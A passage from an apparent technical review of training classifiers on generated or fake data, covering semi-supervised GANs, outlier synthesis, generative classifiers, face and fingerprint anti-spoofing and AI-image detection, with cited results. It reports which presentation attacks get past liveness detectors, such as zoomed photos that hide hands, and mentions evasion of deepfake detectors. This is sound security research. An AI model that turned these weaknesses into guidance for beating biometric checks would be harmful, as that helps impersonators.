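An error rate below 1% from ten labelled examples of each digit is impressive, as is halving the previous best error rate on house numbers. But Salimans and colleagues didn't report results for the same networks trained on the labelled images alone, so the table can't show how much the generated images contributed.

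The training settings also mattered a lot. *Semi-Supervised Learning with GANs* (2018) repeated the method with the same network but smaller batches and longer training. The error rate fell to 5.6% on SVHN with 1,000 labels and to 15.5% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was about three times the original method's lead over its best rival.

### Why better fakes made a worse classifier

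Salimans and colleagues also tried minibatch discrimination, in which the discriminator compares the images in a batch with one another so that it can detect when the generator keeps making the same picture. People recruited online could tell the resulting digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the classifier performed worse than one trained with feature matching, which produced visibly fake digits.

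Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) offered an explanation in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*. If the generator is perfect, the classifier should give every image a 50% probability of being generated. Any classifier can do this without changing how it sorts images into the real classes, by adding the same amount to all $K$ of an image's scores until $Z$ equals 1. A classifier that fits the few labelled images but gets most others wrong can therefore have the lowest possible loss. The theorem assumes a classifier of unlimited capacity. Training might still find a good solution, but the generated images would not help it do so.

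Two clusters of points on a line illustrate which false examples would help a classifier. Class A runs from 0 to 4 and class B from 6 to 10. Only two points have labels, an A at 0 and a B at 6. A boundary halfway between them, at 3, fits both labels but misclassifies every A between 3 and 4.

A perfect generator would produce more points inside the two clusters. These generated points would be as common there as the real ones, so a boundary at 3 would still have the lowest possible loss.

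Now suppose the generator fills the gap between 4 and 6. The classifier must keep its scores for both A and B below zero in the gap, and give every real point a score above zero for at least one class. If each score is a straight line, the score for B is positive at 6 and negative in the gap, so it must be negative everywhere to the left of the gap. The classifier must then assign the real points between 3 and 4 to A, which moves the boundary into the gap without any new labels.

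Dai and colleagues proved a similar result for a classifier's internal features, under assumptions about how the classes are separated and how well training succeeds. They call a generator that fills the space between the classes a complement generator. When they built one by hand for a two-dimensional task with four spiral arms, the classifier learned almost perfect boundaries.

The example also suggests why feature matching works. The average of the two clusters is 5, so a generator that only has to match the average can produce points in the middle of the gap. But it could produce 5 every time, and with ten classes a single point would leave most of the gaps empty.

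### Testing the "bad generator" argument

Dai and colleagues changed the training in three ways. They rewarded the generator for variety and penalised it for images that a separate model rated as too probable. They also encouraged the classifier to choose one class for each unlabelled image, since the original loss did not penalise an even split among all ten.

The best combinations lowered the error rate from 6.83% to 4.25% on SVHN and from 16.14% to 14.41% on CIFAR-10, compared with the paper's own version of feature matching. On MNIST, the average number of errors among 10,000 test digits fell from 85.0 to 79.5.

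Most of the improvement came from making the generated images more varied. The penalty on realistic images tests the argument more directly, but adding it only lowered the error rate on SVHN from 4.25% to 4.19%, and Dai and colleagues didn't try it on CIFAR-10. It accounts for the whole gain on MNIST, but that gain is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about ten errors. They point out that the generated SVHN images were already unrealistic, which left the penalty little to remove. That is a fair explanation, but it means the theorem supports the claim that realistic images are unhelpful much more strongly than the experiments do.

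A realistic generated image can still help if it has a class label, because it is then another training example. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) used two generators. One made realistic images with labels to train the classifier, and the other made bad images to push the classifier's decision boundaries into the gaps between classes.

The extra-class method can be unstable. In *Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs*, Sedeño, Chicano and Toutouh (2026) trained the standard version 30 times on MNIST with 1,000 labelled digits. The median accuracy was 75%, and individual runs ranged from 52% to 90%. Salimans and colleagues had reached 99% with a tenth as many labels, but they used feature matching and a different network. Sedeño and colleagues raised the median to 90% by training several generators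 and discriminators and keeping the best ones after each round.

In Sedeño and colleagues' runs with several networks, accuracy peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to the improving generator, citing Dai and colleagues. That explanation is doubtful because when they used their selection method with a single pair of networks, accuracy rose and then levelled off, even though the final generated digits scored about as well for quality. Competition among the networks may have caused the decline instead.

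Newer methods for learning from few labels mostly do not use a generator. *FATE* (2025) divides the field into two main approaches. One trains a model to give consistent answers when the input or the model changes, and the other uses the model's own confident predictions as labels. FixMatch, a well-known method, combines them.

### Generated negatives in recent work

Research on rejecting unfamiliar images still uses the idea of filling the gaps between classes. Some methods now create the false examples as internal features instead of images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* finds directions in which the features of a class normally vary little, then places artificial points along them at a calibrated distance, close enough to the class to be difficult but far enough that they should lie outside it. In its comparison, it was better than the older feature-based and diffusion-based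 methods at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the real classes. *BootOOD* (2025) also creates false examples from the classifier's own features, partly because making one network handle a wide variety of outliers can lower its ordinary accuracy.

The number of generated examples affects how well a detector still performs on familiar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* varied the share of 10,702 training images that contained artificial objects. A quarter of the full amount gave most of the benefit with no measurable loss on familiar objects. Larger amounts made the detector worse on familiar objects, although its detection of unfamiliar ones kept improving up to the full amount on one of three test sets.

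Adversarial examples can also serve as negatives. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains a classifier to assign high energy to adversarial examples and low energy to real images. Gao and colleagues used the same measure to steer their generator.

### Does modelling the real data prevent mistakes?

A model that has learned what real images look like might be confident only about real images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this idea in their 2014 paper on adversarial examples, using a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM). An MP-DBM learns to predict any missing part of its data from the rest, so it acts as a classifier when the missing part is the label.

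"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the MP-DBM because it classified digits well by itself and its gradients could be calculated for an attack. Most other generative models needed a separate classifier on top, and an attack might have fooled only that classifier. The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of digits altered with a perturbation limit of 0.25. The ordinary deep network in the same paper misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with the same limit.

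This shows that a generative model isn't automatically robust. But it was only one model on one simple dataset, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy acknowledged that another form of generative training might work. They also reported only the model's error rate, not its confidence or the probability it assigned to the altered images, so their results don't show whether it could have flagged those images as unusual.

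*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) found that generative classifiers took larger changes to fool than an ordinary classifier, but were very confident in the wrong answer when an attack succeeded. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained generative models on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. Three types of model assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images.

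For one of these models, the average gap was 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, so the model assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. A rule that rejected improbable images would have accepted the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to simple statistics such as how much the pixels vary, which have little to do with what a picture shows.

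The strongest evidence in favour of generative classifiers comes from diffusion models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to an image and have the model predict that noise once for each class. A model told that it is looking at a cat should predict the noise on a cat photograph more accurately than one told that it is looking at a dog. If $\ell_y$ is the weighted average error for class $y$, the classifier's probability is

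$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\ell_y}}{\sum_k e^{-\ell_k}}$$

Before this step, they adjust the image to make it more probable under the model, which can undo some of an attacker's changes. Without adversarial training, the classifier kept 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a limit of 8/255, 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Its lead was larger against kinds of attack that those networks hadn't trained on.

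Attacks on this kind of system are hard to get right, so the figure may be too high. When Chen and colleagues improved the attack on an earlier defence, which used a diffusion model to clean images before classifying them, the defence's measured robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53%.

It is also unclear whether the generative approach itself is responsible for the good results. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compared several generative classifiers on sketches of familiar objects. Only the diffusion classifier did unusually well, out of three kinds, which suggests that training to remove noise was responsible. The computation needed to run generative classifiers is another obstacle. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that they handled realistic changes in the data better, but describes the computation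 they need as "impractically high", especially for diffusion models.

For now, diffusion models are more useful as training aids. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves adversarial training by using diffusion-generated images and by aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. Neither technique slows down the finished classifier.

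### Flaws that discriminators miss

New classifiers can easily detect a finished generator's images, which shows that discriminators don't catch every flaw. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) investigated what happens when the next generators have to fool those classifiers too.

They used StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. In the first round, they trained many copies independently, froze them, and trained new classifiers to distinguish their output from real photographs. Each classifier trained on images from 15 generators and was then tested on others, because classifiers trained on only one often failed to recognise the rest. In every later round, they trained new generators from scratch with the loss

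$$-\log D(G(z)) \;-\; \phi \sum_{j} \log C_j(G(z))$$

Here $C_j$ is the probability of "real" given by a frozen classifier from earlier round $j$, and $\phi$ sets the weight of those classifiers. Setting $\phi$ to 0.001 was enough. The table shows the percentage of generated faces that each round's classifiers detected when the faces came from generators the classifiers hadn't trained on.

| Classifiers from | Round 1 faces | Round 2 faces | Round 3 faces | Round 4 faces | Round 5 faces |
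|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 2 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 3 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 4 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 5 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |

The generators learned to avoid the flaws that earlier classifiers had detected, but new classifiers then detected others. A standard measure of image quality barely changed from round to round, so the generators had apparently replaced one set of flaws with another without making their images more like real photographs.

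More surprisingly, generators that started from different random weights moved to largely the same new flaws. Otherwise, a classifier trained on 15 of them couldn't have recognised the others. The fall from 99.3% to 85.8% along the diagonal suggests that the flaws were beginning to vary more by the fifth round.

Pathak and Dufour don't establish why discriminators leave these flaws. One likely reason is that a discriminator trains against a single generator that keeps changing, while the new classifiers could train fully on a fixed set of images from many generators.

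A classifier retrained only on the latest fakes can lose its ability to detect older ones. In the bottom row, the fifth-round classifiers caught most of the newest faces but fewer than 1% of the original ones. When the generators had to fool only the previous round's classifiers, their images alternated between two sets of flaws, and classifiers from two rounds earlier could detect them again. Keeping the old images in the training set is an obvious remedy, but Pathak and Dufour didn't test a classifier trained on all the rounds together.

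The classifier's design also affected which flaws it found. Generators trained to fool one ResNet-50 classifier also fooled other ResNet-50s, which detected only 5% of their faces. Inception-v3, a different network of similar size, still detected 51%. Generators trained to fool one MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, often didn't fool other MobileNetV2s, apparently because each had learned only some of the available flaws.

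Pathak and Dufour repeated the experiment with a simpler generator, a small GAN that drew handwritten digits, but it was less successful. It learned to fool the classifier it trained against but not others of the same design. Giving that classifier more weight only ruined the digits.

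## Face and fingerprint recognition trained on photos, masks and moulds

Face ID unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it. One group of neural networks checks whether the face matches the owner's. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, a separate network "trained to spot and resist spoofing" guards against the use of photos or masks. Apple needs both because a good mask of the owner ought to match the owner's face.

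### What Apple has disclosed about Face ID

Face ID captures both a depth map of the face and a flat infrared picture. Its camera makes the depth map by projecting more than 30,000 infrared dots, according to Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017). The phone randomly varies the order of these captures and projects a pattern specific to that device, which makes Face ID harder to fool with a recording.

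The depth map should expose a printed photo, because the photo is flat. A mask has the depth of a face, so detecting one probably depends on finer clues, such as how its surface reflects infrared light.

Apple developed the matching networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from volunteers. The anti-spoofing network presumably trained on photos and masks, since those are the attacks it is meant to stop, but Apple doesn't say how many it used, what the masks were made of or whether any were computer-generated. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's phone at about one in a million, but neither document gives a rate for masks. Security researchers have reported bypassing Face ID.

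Apple probably gets few new examples of spoofs from customers' phones. The phone discards each face image after converting it to numbers, which never leave the device. In 2017 Apple described one exception, a diagnostic mode that saves images from a week of unlocking attempts and lets the user choose which to send. Apple therefore most likely makes most of its training spoofs itself.

### Building a collection of attacks

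Academic researchers publish far more about their training data. They film volunteers' faces, then film copies of those faces, such as printed photographs, videos replayed on a screen, and masks. The cameras and rooms should be the same for both, because otherwise a network can tell real faces from copies by the camera or the background.

*UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these collections grew. Print-Attack had 200 videos of real faces and 200 of printed photos, from 50 people. Replay-Attack, with 1,300 clips, added phone and tablet screens. Replay-Attack also puts different people in the training, tuning and test sets, so a detector can't score well by memorising faces. The later HiFiMask has more than 54,600 videos of 75 people and 225 realistic masks, filmed with seven types of sensor.

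*Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) pooled 12 public collections. The researchers kept every fifth frame of each video, then found and aligned the face. This produced 0.7 million real images and 1.5 million fake ones, which they sorted into prints, replays, masks and mannequins. Those totals overstate the variety, since frames from one video look much alike and some collections contain only about 50 people.

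### The traces that copying leaves

A copy of a face usually carries some trace of how it was made. One of the best-known traces is moiré, the bands that appear when a camera films a screen. They appear because the screen and the camera's sensor are both grids, while skin has no such grid. If the screen's pixels repeat every 1.1 camera pixels, the two grids line up every 11 camera pixels, and faint bands appear at that spacing.

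Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, built a detector around several older tools for finding these traces:

- Frequency analysis breaks a picture into repeating waves, which makes the regular patterns left by screens and printers easier to find.
- Local binary patterns record which of a pixel's eight neighbours are at least as bright as it is. Paper, silicone and skin tend to produce different mixtures of the 256 possible patterns.
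- Edge detection can expose the rim of a mask or the border of a screen.

Many of these traces depend on the equipment. If the spacing of the screen's pixels in the image changes from 1.1 camera pixels to 1.02 with a new camera, the spacing of the moiré bands grows from 11 camera pixels to 51. A network that had learned to detect the narrow bands might miss the wide ones.

### A live-or-spoof label or a depth map

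The simplest training gives each picture one label, live or spoof, and uses the ordinary classification loss, which leaves the network free to rely on shortcuts. An alternative is to make the network estimate the depth of the face at each of $N$ points in an ordinary colour picture:

$$L_{\text{depth}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat d_i - d_i\big)^2$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the network's estimate at point $i$ and $d_i$ is the target. For a live face, the targets describe its shape, with the nose closer to the camera than the ears. For a print or a screen, every target is zero. A grid of 32 by 32 points provides 1,024 targets per picture, compared with one from a live-or-spoof label. Unlike Face ID, the finished system needs no infrared sensor.

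The extra targets give the network more information about faces, but it can still learn shortcuts. A sharp print has almost the same shading as the face it copies, so the network has to detect the print from some other cue, which could be the banding left by one printer.

A mask's true depth map can't serve as the training signal because it looks much like that of a live face. Labelling the mask as flat would train the network on a false shape. Zhang and colleagues describe depth maps and reflection maps as widely used training targets, but say that methods with impressive results on familiar data often fail under new conditions.

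### Attacks accepted and genuine users refused

The international standard for testing these systems, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects as attackers.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured both for 82 algorithms at NIST. Each algorithm gave a picture a score between −1, meaning certainly genuine, and +1, meaning certainly an attack. For a threshold $T$, the two rates are

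$$\text{APCER}(T) = \frac{\text{attacks scoring below } T}{\text{all attacks}}, \qquad \text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{\text{genuine users scoring } T \text{ or more}}{\text{all genuine users}}$$

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more genuine users. One of the best algorithms, kakao-001, accepted 7% of one type of attack when its threshold was set to refuse 1% of genuine users. When the threshold was set to accept 1% of those attacks, it refused 10.5% of genuine users.

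Suppose a bank receives 100,000 login attempts, of which 100 are attacks of this type. With the first threshold, the algorithm accepts seven attacks and refuses 999 genuine customers. With the second, it accepts one attack and refuses about 10,490 genuine customers. The stricter threshold therefore stops six more attacks but refuses roughly 9,500 more customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a fraud costs and how easily a refused customer can log in another way.

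Researchers often report the average of the two error rates. A system that accepts everybody makes no errors on genuine users and is wrong about every attack, so its average error is 50%, the same as random guessing. A system with a low average can still do poorly on either attacks or genuine users.

### New cameras and new attacks

Spoof detectors have become much better at handling data like their training data. *A survey of deep learning for face presentation attack detection* (2025) credits this to deep learning and large datasets, which replaced unreliable hand-designed features. But a detector that does well on new videos from the dataset it was trained on often does badly on other datasets. *DINOFAS* (2026) still describes the drop in performance as considerable and attributes it to differences in cameras, lighting, image quality, surroundings and the objects used in attacks.

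A detector's accuracy can fall to chance when it is tested on a collection it wasn't trained on. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) reports accuracy between 35% and 70% in most cases for networks trained on one collection and tested on others. Accuracy below 50% on a balanced test is worse than chance, which suggests that some of the clues a network had learned indicated the wrong answer in the new collection.

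Some tests change both the camera and the attack. In one from *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025), the model trains on real faces from one collection, then has to distinguish real faces in another collection from a single type of attack. The researchers repeat this for each of 14 attack types. Their method uses no spoof images in training, so it can't learn the quirks of particular prints or masks. New attacks also keep appearing, and *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) provides a test collection for one of them.

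The best recent results come from large models already trained on many images. Zhang and colleagues started with a multimodal language model, which processes both pictures and text. Their version gives a quick first answer, then chooses tools such as zooming, frequency analysis or edge detection and uses the results to give a final answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote step-by-step investigations of 16,172 pictures to teach the model this procedure. For each picture, Gemini received a hint about the type of attack and the predictions of small networks trained on each tool's output. A final stage of training used only live-or-spoof labels. It rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded the use of several different tools when the answer was correct.

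The team trained the detector on a large collection, CelebA-Spoof, and tested it on 11 others. The table gives the average of the two error rates for some of these 11. The earlier method is *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing*, which also uses a multimodal language model but writes only a one-sentence explanation.

| Test collection | Earlier method | Tool-using model |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-MFSD | 1.11% | 0.00% |
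| HKBU-MARs-V1+ (masks) | 18.64% | 3.48% |
| SiW | 4.02% | 8.35% |
| WMCA | 20.07% | 9.78% |
| OULU-NPU | 14.86% | 14.45% |
| HiFiMask | 28.23% | 17.97% |
| Mean of all 11 | 11.30% | 7.54% |

The new model cut the mean error by a third, which is substantial progress. The gain on HKBU-MARs is especially encouraging because that collection includes attacks missing from the training data. But the new model was worse than the old one on three of the 11 collections and still performed poorly on realistic masks. A version that could only zoom in had a mean error of 10.63%, so most of the improvement comes from the other tools.

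The model's written investigations are less convincing as explanations, because it learned to write them from examples whose author had a hint about the answer. A plausible account of moiré bands therefore doesn't prove that the bands determined the decision.

### Physical and digital attacks together

An attacker can use software on a phone or computer to pass a false image straight to the recognition system, as if it came from the camera. The image may be a deepfake, an adversarial example or an entirely generated face. It need not contain any trace of paper, screen or silicone, so a detector trained only on physical copies has few cues to use.

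Ma and colleagues organised a challenge in 2025 to find detectors that could handle both physical and digital attacks. Their collection has 18,250 videos of real faces and 679,097 fakes, covering 14 types of physical attack and 40 types of digital attack. Teams trained their detectors on relatively simple attacks and were tested on more advanced ones. Of the 137 teams, 12 reached the final, with average error rates ranging from 0.144% to 32.81%.

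Accuracy alone would have hidden much of that spread. One team classified 92.35% of the test set correctly but had an average error of 25.22%. In the full collection, a detector that called every video fake would be 97% accurate.

The winning team, Facevengers, combined CLIP with a network that compresses photographs and reconstructs them. Each reconstruction shows the same scene as the original but has faint textures left by the network, so a detector trained on such pairs learns to look for those textures rather than the subject of the picture.

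Other teams also changed the spoof images to remove easy clues. FaceGuardians generated spoofs for every live picture in the training set, so that a person's identity couldn't reveal the label. Its average error was 8.11%. CMSR treated a print or replay as a real face with traces of forgery on top. It filtered out some of the moiré, reflections and colour distortion, then used the cleaned pictures as extra examples of live faces. This labelling is risky because the detector learns to accept any traces the filter leaves behind. CMSR still finished fifth, with an error of 4.62%.

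The team LNL taught its network to reconstruct the face in three dimensions and also gave it frequency information, but it was still one of the weaker entries, with an error of 26.24%. This is a poor test of depth supervision because most of the attacks in the collection were digital and had no flat sheet of paper to detect.

AKLab's third-placed result, 0.53%, would be hard to reproduce at a door or on a phone because the method needs a whole batch of test images at once. AKLab started with 13 known live faces, then labelled the 100 most similar test images as live.

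The winner's 0.144% error is weak evidence of how well it would work with unfamiliar cameras. The physical attacks all came from three earlier collections, so the test may have included new kinds of attack but no new sources of images. Zhang and colleagues' test across 11 collections is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar cameras, and its errors were much higher.

### Independent government tests

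For the NIST test, Ngan and colleagues kept about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones on their own computers and ran the companies' software there, so the companies couldn't tune their detectors to the test images. They also withheld the names of the attacks that few algorithms detected well. But all the attacks were already public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them.

The table shows how many impersonation attempts got through when each algorithm rejected 1% of genuine users. The middle column shows the best algorithm's result for each attack, and the last column shows the results of one strong algorithm, idrnd-001, on every attack.

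| Attack | Best algorithm | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or on-screen photo | 0% | 0% |
| The same photos, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 42% |

An attacker can choose the method that works best, so a detector's result on its worst type of attack matters more than its average. A detector that stops every photo offers little protection if 42% of another kind of attack gets through. A combination of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that the four had learned partly different clues.

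Those clues include the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands, which were usually visible in the ordinary photo attacks. When Ngan and colleagues tested pictures zoomed in to exclude them, errors rose for every algorithm. Of the four algorithms that had accepted none of the ordinary photos, idemia-011 now accepted 2.8%, and alice-001 dropped out of the top ten, where the lowest-ranked algorithms accepted about 6%. Hands are a sensible thing to look for when they are in view, but an attacker can keep them out of the picture.

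The NIST test covered only passive software, which analyzes an ordinary picture or video and requires no action from the user. It didn't cover depth sensors like Apple's or active systems that make the user turn their head or blink.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested both passive and active systems. In the first round, six active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, and none met the target of less than 3%. The systems were better at stopping attacks. Each ran on both iPhones and Android phones, and 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone met the target for the simplest class of attack, but only six did for the more sophisticated classes. Most combinations also rejected older users significantly more often.

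Passive systems had the opposite problem in the results reported in March 2026. Eight of 12 met the requirement for genuine users, but only one met the requirement for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so a detector can be both secure and convenient in a demanding test.

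### Manufactured fingerprint spoofs

Fingerprint scanners have a similar problem with moulded copies. Making physical spoofs is slow because someone must collect fingerprints, cast them in several materials and scan every cast. Collecting prints also raises privacy concerns. In *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation*, Abbas, Purnapatra and colleagues (2025) tried to generate both the live prints and the spoofs by computer.

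The researchers trained two generators on 20,844 real prints from 338 people. They then trained eight networks called CycleGANs to make a live print look like a cast in a particular material, such as gelatine, latex, silicone or wood glue. A CycleGAN learns from separate collections of live prints and casts, so it doesn't need both from the same finger. A second generator translates the altered print back, and training penalises any difference between the result and the original. This encourages the network to keep the ridges and change only the surface.

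To find out whether these prints were useful, Abbas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish live prints from spoofs. They tested it on 1,000 real scans, half live and half spoofs.

| Training data | Accuracy on real scans |
|---|---|
| 3,000 real scans | 97% |
| Synthetic prints only | 52% |
| Synthetic prints and a quarter of the real data | 81% |
| Synthetic prints and all the real data | 100% |

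On a test this size, 52% is indistinguishable from guessing. The synthetic spoofs could not replace real ones, even though the live prints they were based on looked realistic by the usual measures, including an average quality score higher than that of real prints. That score measures how useful a print is for identifying a finger, whereas spoof detection depends on subtle differences between skin and a cast.

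Abbas and colleagues mainly blame the difference between scanners. The generators and CycleGANs were trained on images from Crossmatch scanners, while the test images came from a DigitalPersona scanner. This explanation is plausible, since face detectors perform badly on images from new cameras. Testing the same detector on real Crossmatch scans would be an easy way to check it, but they report no such test.

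Another possible cause is that all of the synthetic spoofs, but none of the synthetic live prints, had passed through a CycleGAN. If the CycleGANs left faint marks on the images, the detector could separate the training classes by those marks, which a real cast would not have, and learn nothing about gelatine or latex.

The synthetic prints also seem less varied than real ones. At the matching program's recommended threshold, only 57 of a million pairs of real prints from different people matched. For synthetic prints from one of the generators, more than 8% of the pairs that should not have matched did. Abbas and colleagues used a stricter threshold to lower this rate, but that doesn't make the prints more varied.

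The rise from 52% to 81% shows how much a small amount of real data can help, since a quarter of the real training set is only about 750 scans. Abbas and colleagues don't report results for a detector trained on those scans alone, so we can't tell whether adding the synthetic prints raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for the synthetic prints: adding them to all the real data removed the remaining 30 errors. This suggests that synthetic spoofs can be a useful supplement when a developer already has real ones from the right scanner. However, all six spoof materials in the test were also in the real training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic prints would help against a material new to the detector.

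## Detectors trained on AI-generated images

A spoof detector for faces only has to judge faces, but a detector of AI-generated images may receive a picture of anything. New generators also keep appearing, so developers train on the fakes they can get now and hope that the detector will also recognise images from later generators. To get these fakes, some developers run an existing generator, while others alter real photographs or steer a generator towards pictures that the detector gets wrong.

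### Images from a single generator

*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) tested whether a detector trained on one generator could recognise fakes from others. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, half real and half from 20 versions of ProGAN, an early GAN. They applied blurring and JPEG compression to the training images to prepare the detector for pictures that had undergone ordinary processing.

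On the images released with the paper, *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.97 for the detector. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen photograph. It stayed above 0.94 after blurring and compression. The result is impressive because the fakes came from 11 generators, including ProGAN, and ten of the 11 were new to the detector. One likely reason the detector worked on new generators is that GANs enlarge small grids of numbers into full-sized pictures, which leaves similar regular patterns whatever the picture shows.

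*[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021) reproduced the experiments with one exception. The researchers misunderstood the name of one processing option and used a variation of that option, which improved the results.

The detector did much worse on later generators. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*, compared it with newer methods on fakes from 15 sources, including these:

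| Source of the fakes | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| StyleGAN | 99.54% | 85.73% |
| StarGAN | 98.15% | 91.65% |
| CycleGAN | 93.46% | 85.16% |
| Face swaps | 89.03% | 53.49% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.88% | 51.57% |
| Midjourney | 55.89% | 52.61% |

Average precision depends only on how the detector ranks the images, while accuracy also depends on its threshold. The detector ranks face swaps fairly well, but its accuracy on them is close to chance because its threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold would help, but a developer would need examples of the new fakes to know where to put it. For Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, even the ranking is nearly random, so no threshold would work well.

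In 2021, before Stable Diffusion existed, *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* compared several detectors and concluded that reliable tools were still very far off. The detectors were less accurate when the test images differed from the training images, and when images had been compressed or resized.

Other detectors learned more from the same ProGAN images, so the choice of training images was only part of the problem. UnivFD, for example, adds a small classifier to CLIP and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It reached an average precision of 86.00% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

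He and colleagues also started with a frozen, pre-trained image encoder. They trained a small network to compress and then reproduce the encoder's features for images of one class, either real or generated. If $f(x)$ is the list of features, $E$ compresses it and $D$ restores it, the errors are

$$A(x) = \big|\,f(x) - D(E(f(x)))\,\big|$$

The network reproduces the features of the other class less accurately, so a second small network can classify an image from the first network's errors. With ProGAN as the only source of fakes, this method scored 93.55% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 72.52% on Midjourney, where two other methods in the comparison scored above 92%.

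Freezing most of the network failed as a defence against fooling images in 2025, but it seems to help in detecting AI-generated images. A fully trainable network can adapt every layer to ProGAN's particular traces, while a frozen encoder limits the detector to features learned from a much wider range of pictures. Those features are more likely to be useful for detecting images from other generators.

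*Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained against a second network. The second network is trained to predict, from the detector's features, which generator made an image and what the image shows. The detector is trained to make this difficult while still separating real images from fakes, which should leave it with features that many generators share. With only 320 training images, it was more than 80% accurate on public datasets.

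### Fakes made from real photographs

Face-swapping software pastes one person's face onto another's head. It can leave a join around the face, and the face may differ from the rest of the picture in colour, sharpness or position. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) trained a detector to find these flaws without using any deepfakes.

Earlier researchers had imitated face swaps by blending photographs of two people. Shiohara and Yamasaki instead blended each photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself. Their program makes two copies and changes the colour, brightness, contrast or sharpness of one of them. It also resizes and shifts the copy that will supply the face. Then it draws a mask around the face, distorts the mask's outline, softens its edge and combines the two copies:

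$$I_{SB} = I_s \odot M + I_t \odot (1-M)$$

$I_s$ is the copy that supplies the face, $I_t$ supplies everything else, and $M$ is the mask, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Suppose a patch of skin has brightness 0.60 in the first copy and 0.50 in the second. The result is 0.60 where the mask is 1, 0.55 where it is 0.5 and 0.50 where it is 0. The program sometimes multiplies the whole mask by a factor as low as 0.25. Even the centre of the face then changes only from 0.50 to 0.525, which makes the fake very hard to notice.

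Shiohara and Yamasaki gave the label "real" to $I_t$, the unblended copy, whose colours may also be altered. If they had used the untouched photographs as the real images, the detector could have learned to call any picture with altered colours fake.

The training frames came from 720 real videos, and the test data were five collections of deepfakes from other sources. The table compares this way of making fakes with the older one, using the same type of network for both.

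| Test collection | AUC, two people blended | AUC, one photograph blended with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF v2 | 69.40% | 93.18% |
| DeepFakeDetection | 97.50% | 97.56% |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 66.55% | 72.42% |
| The challenge's preview set | 68.71% | 86.15% |
| FFIW | 85.69% | 84.83% |

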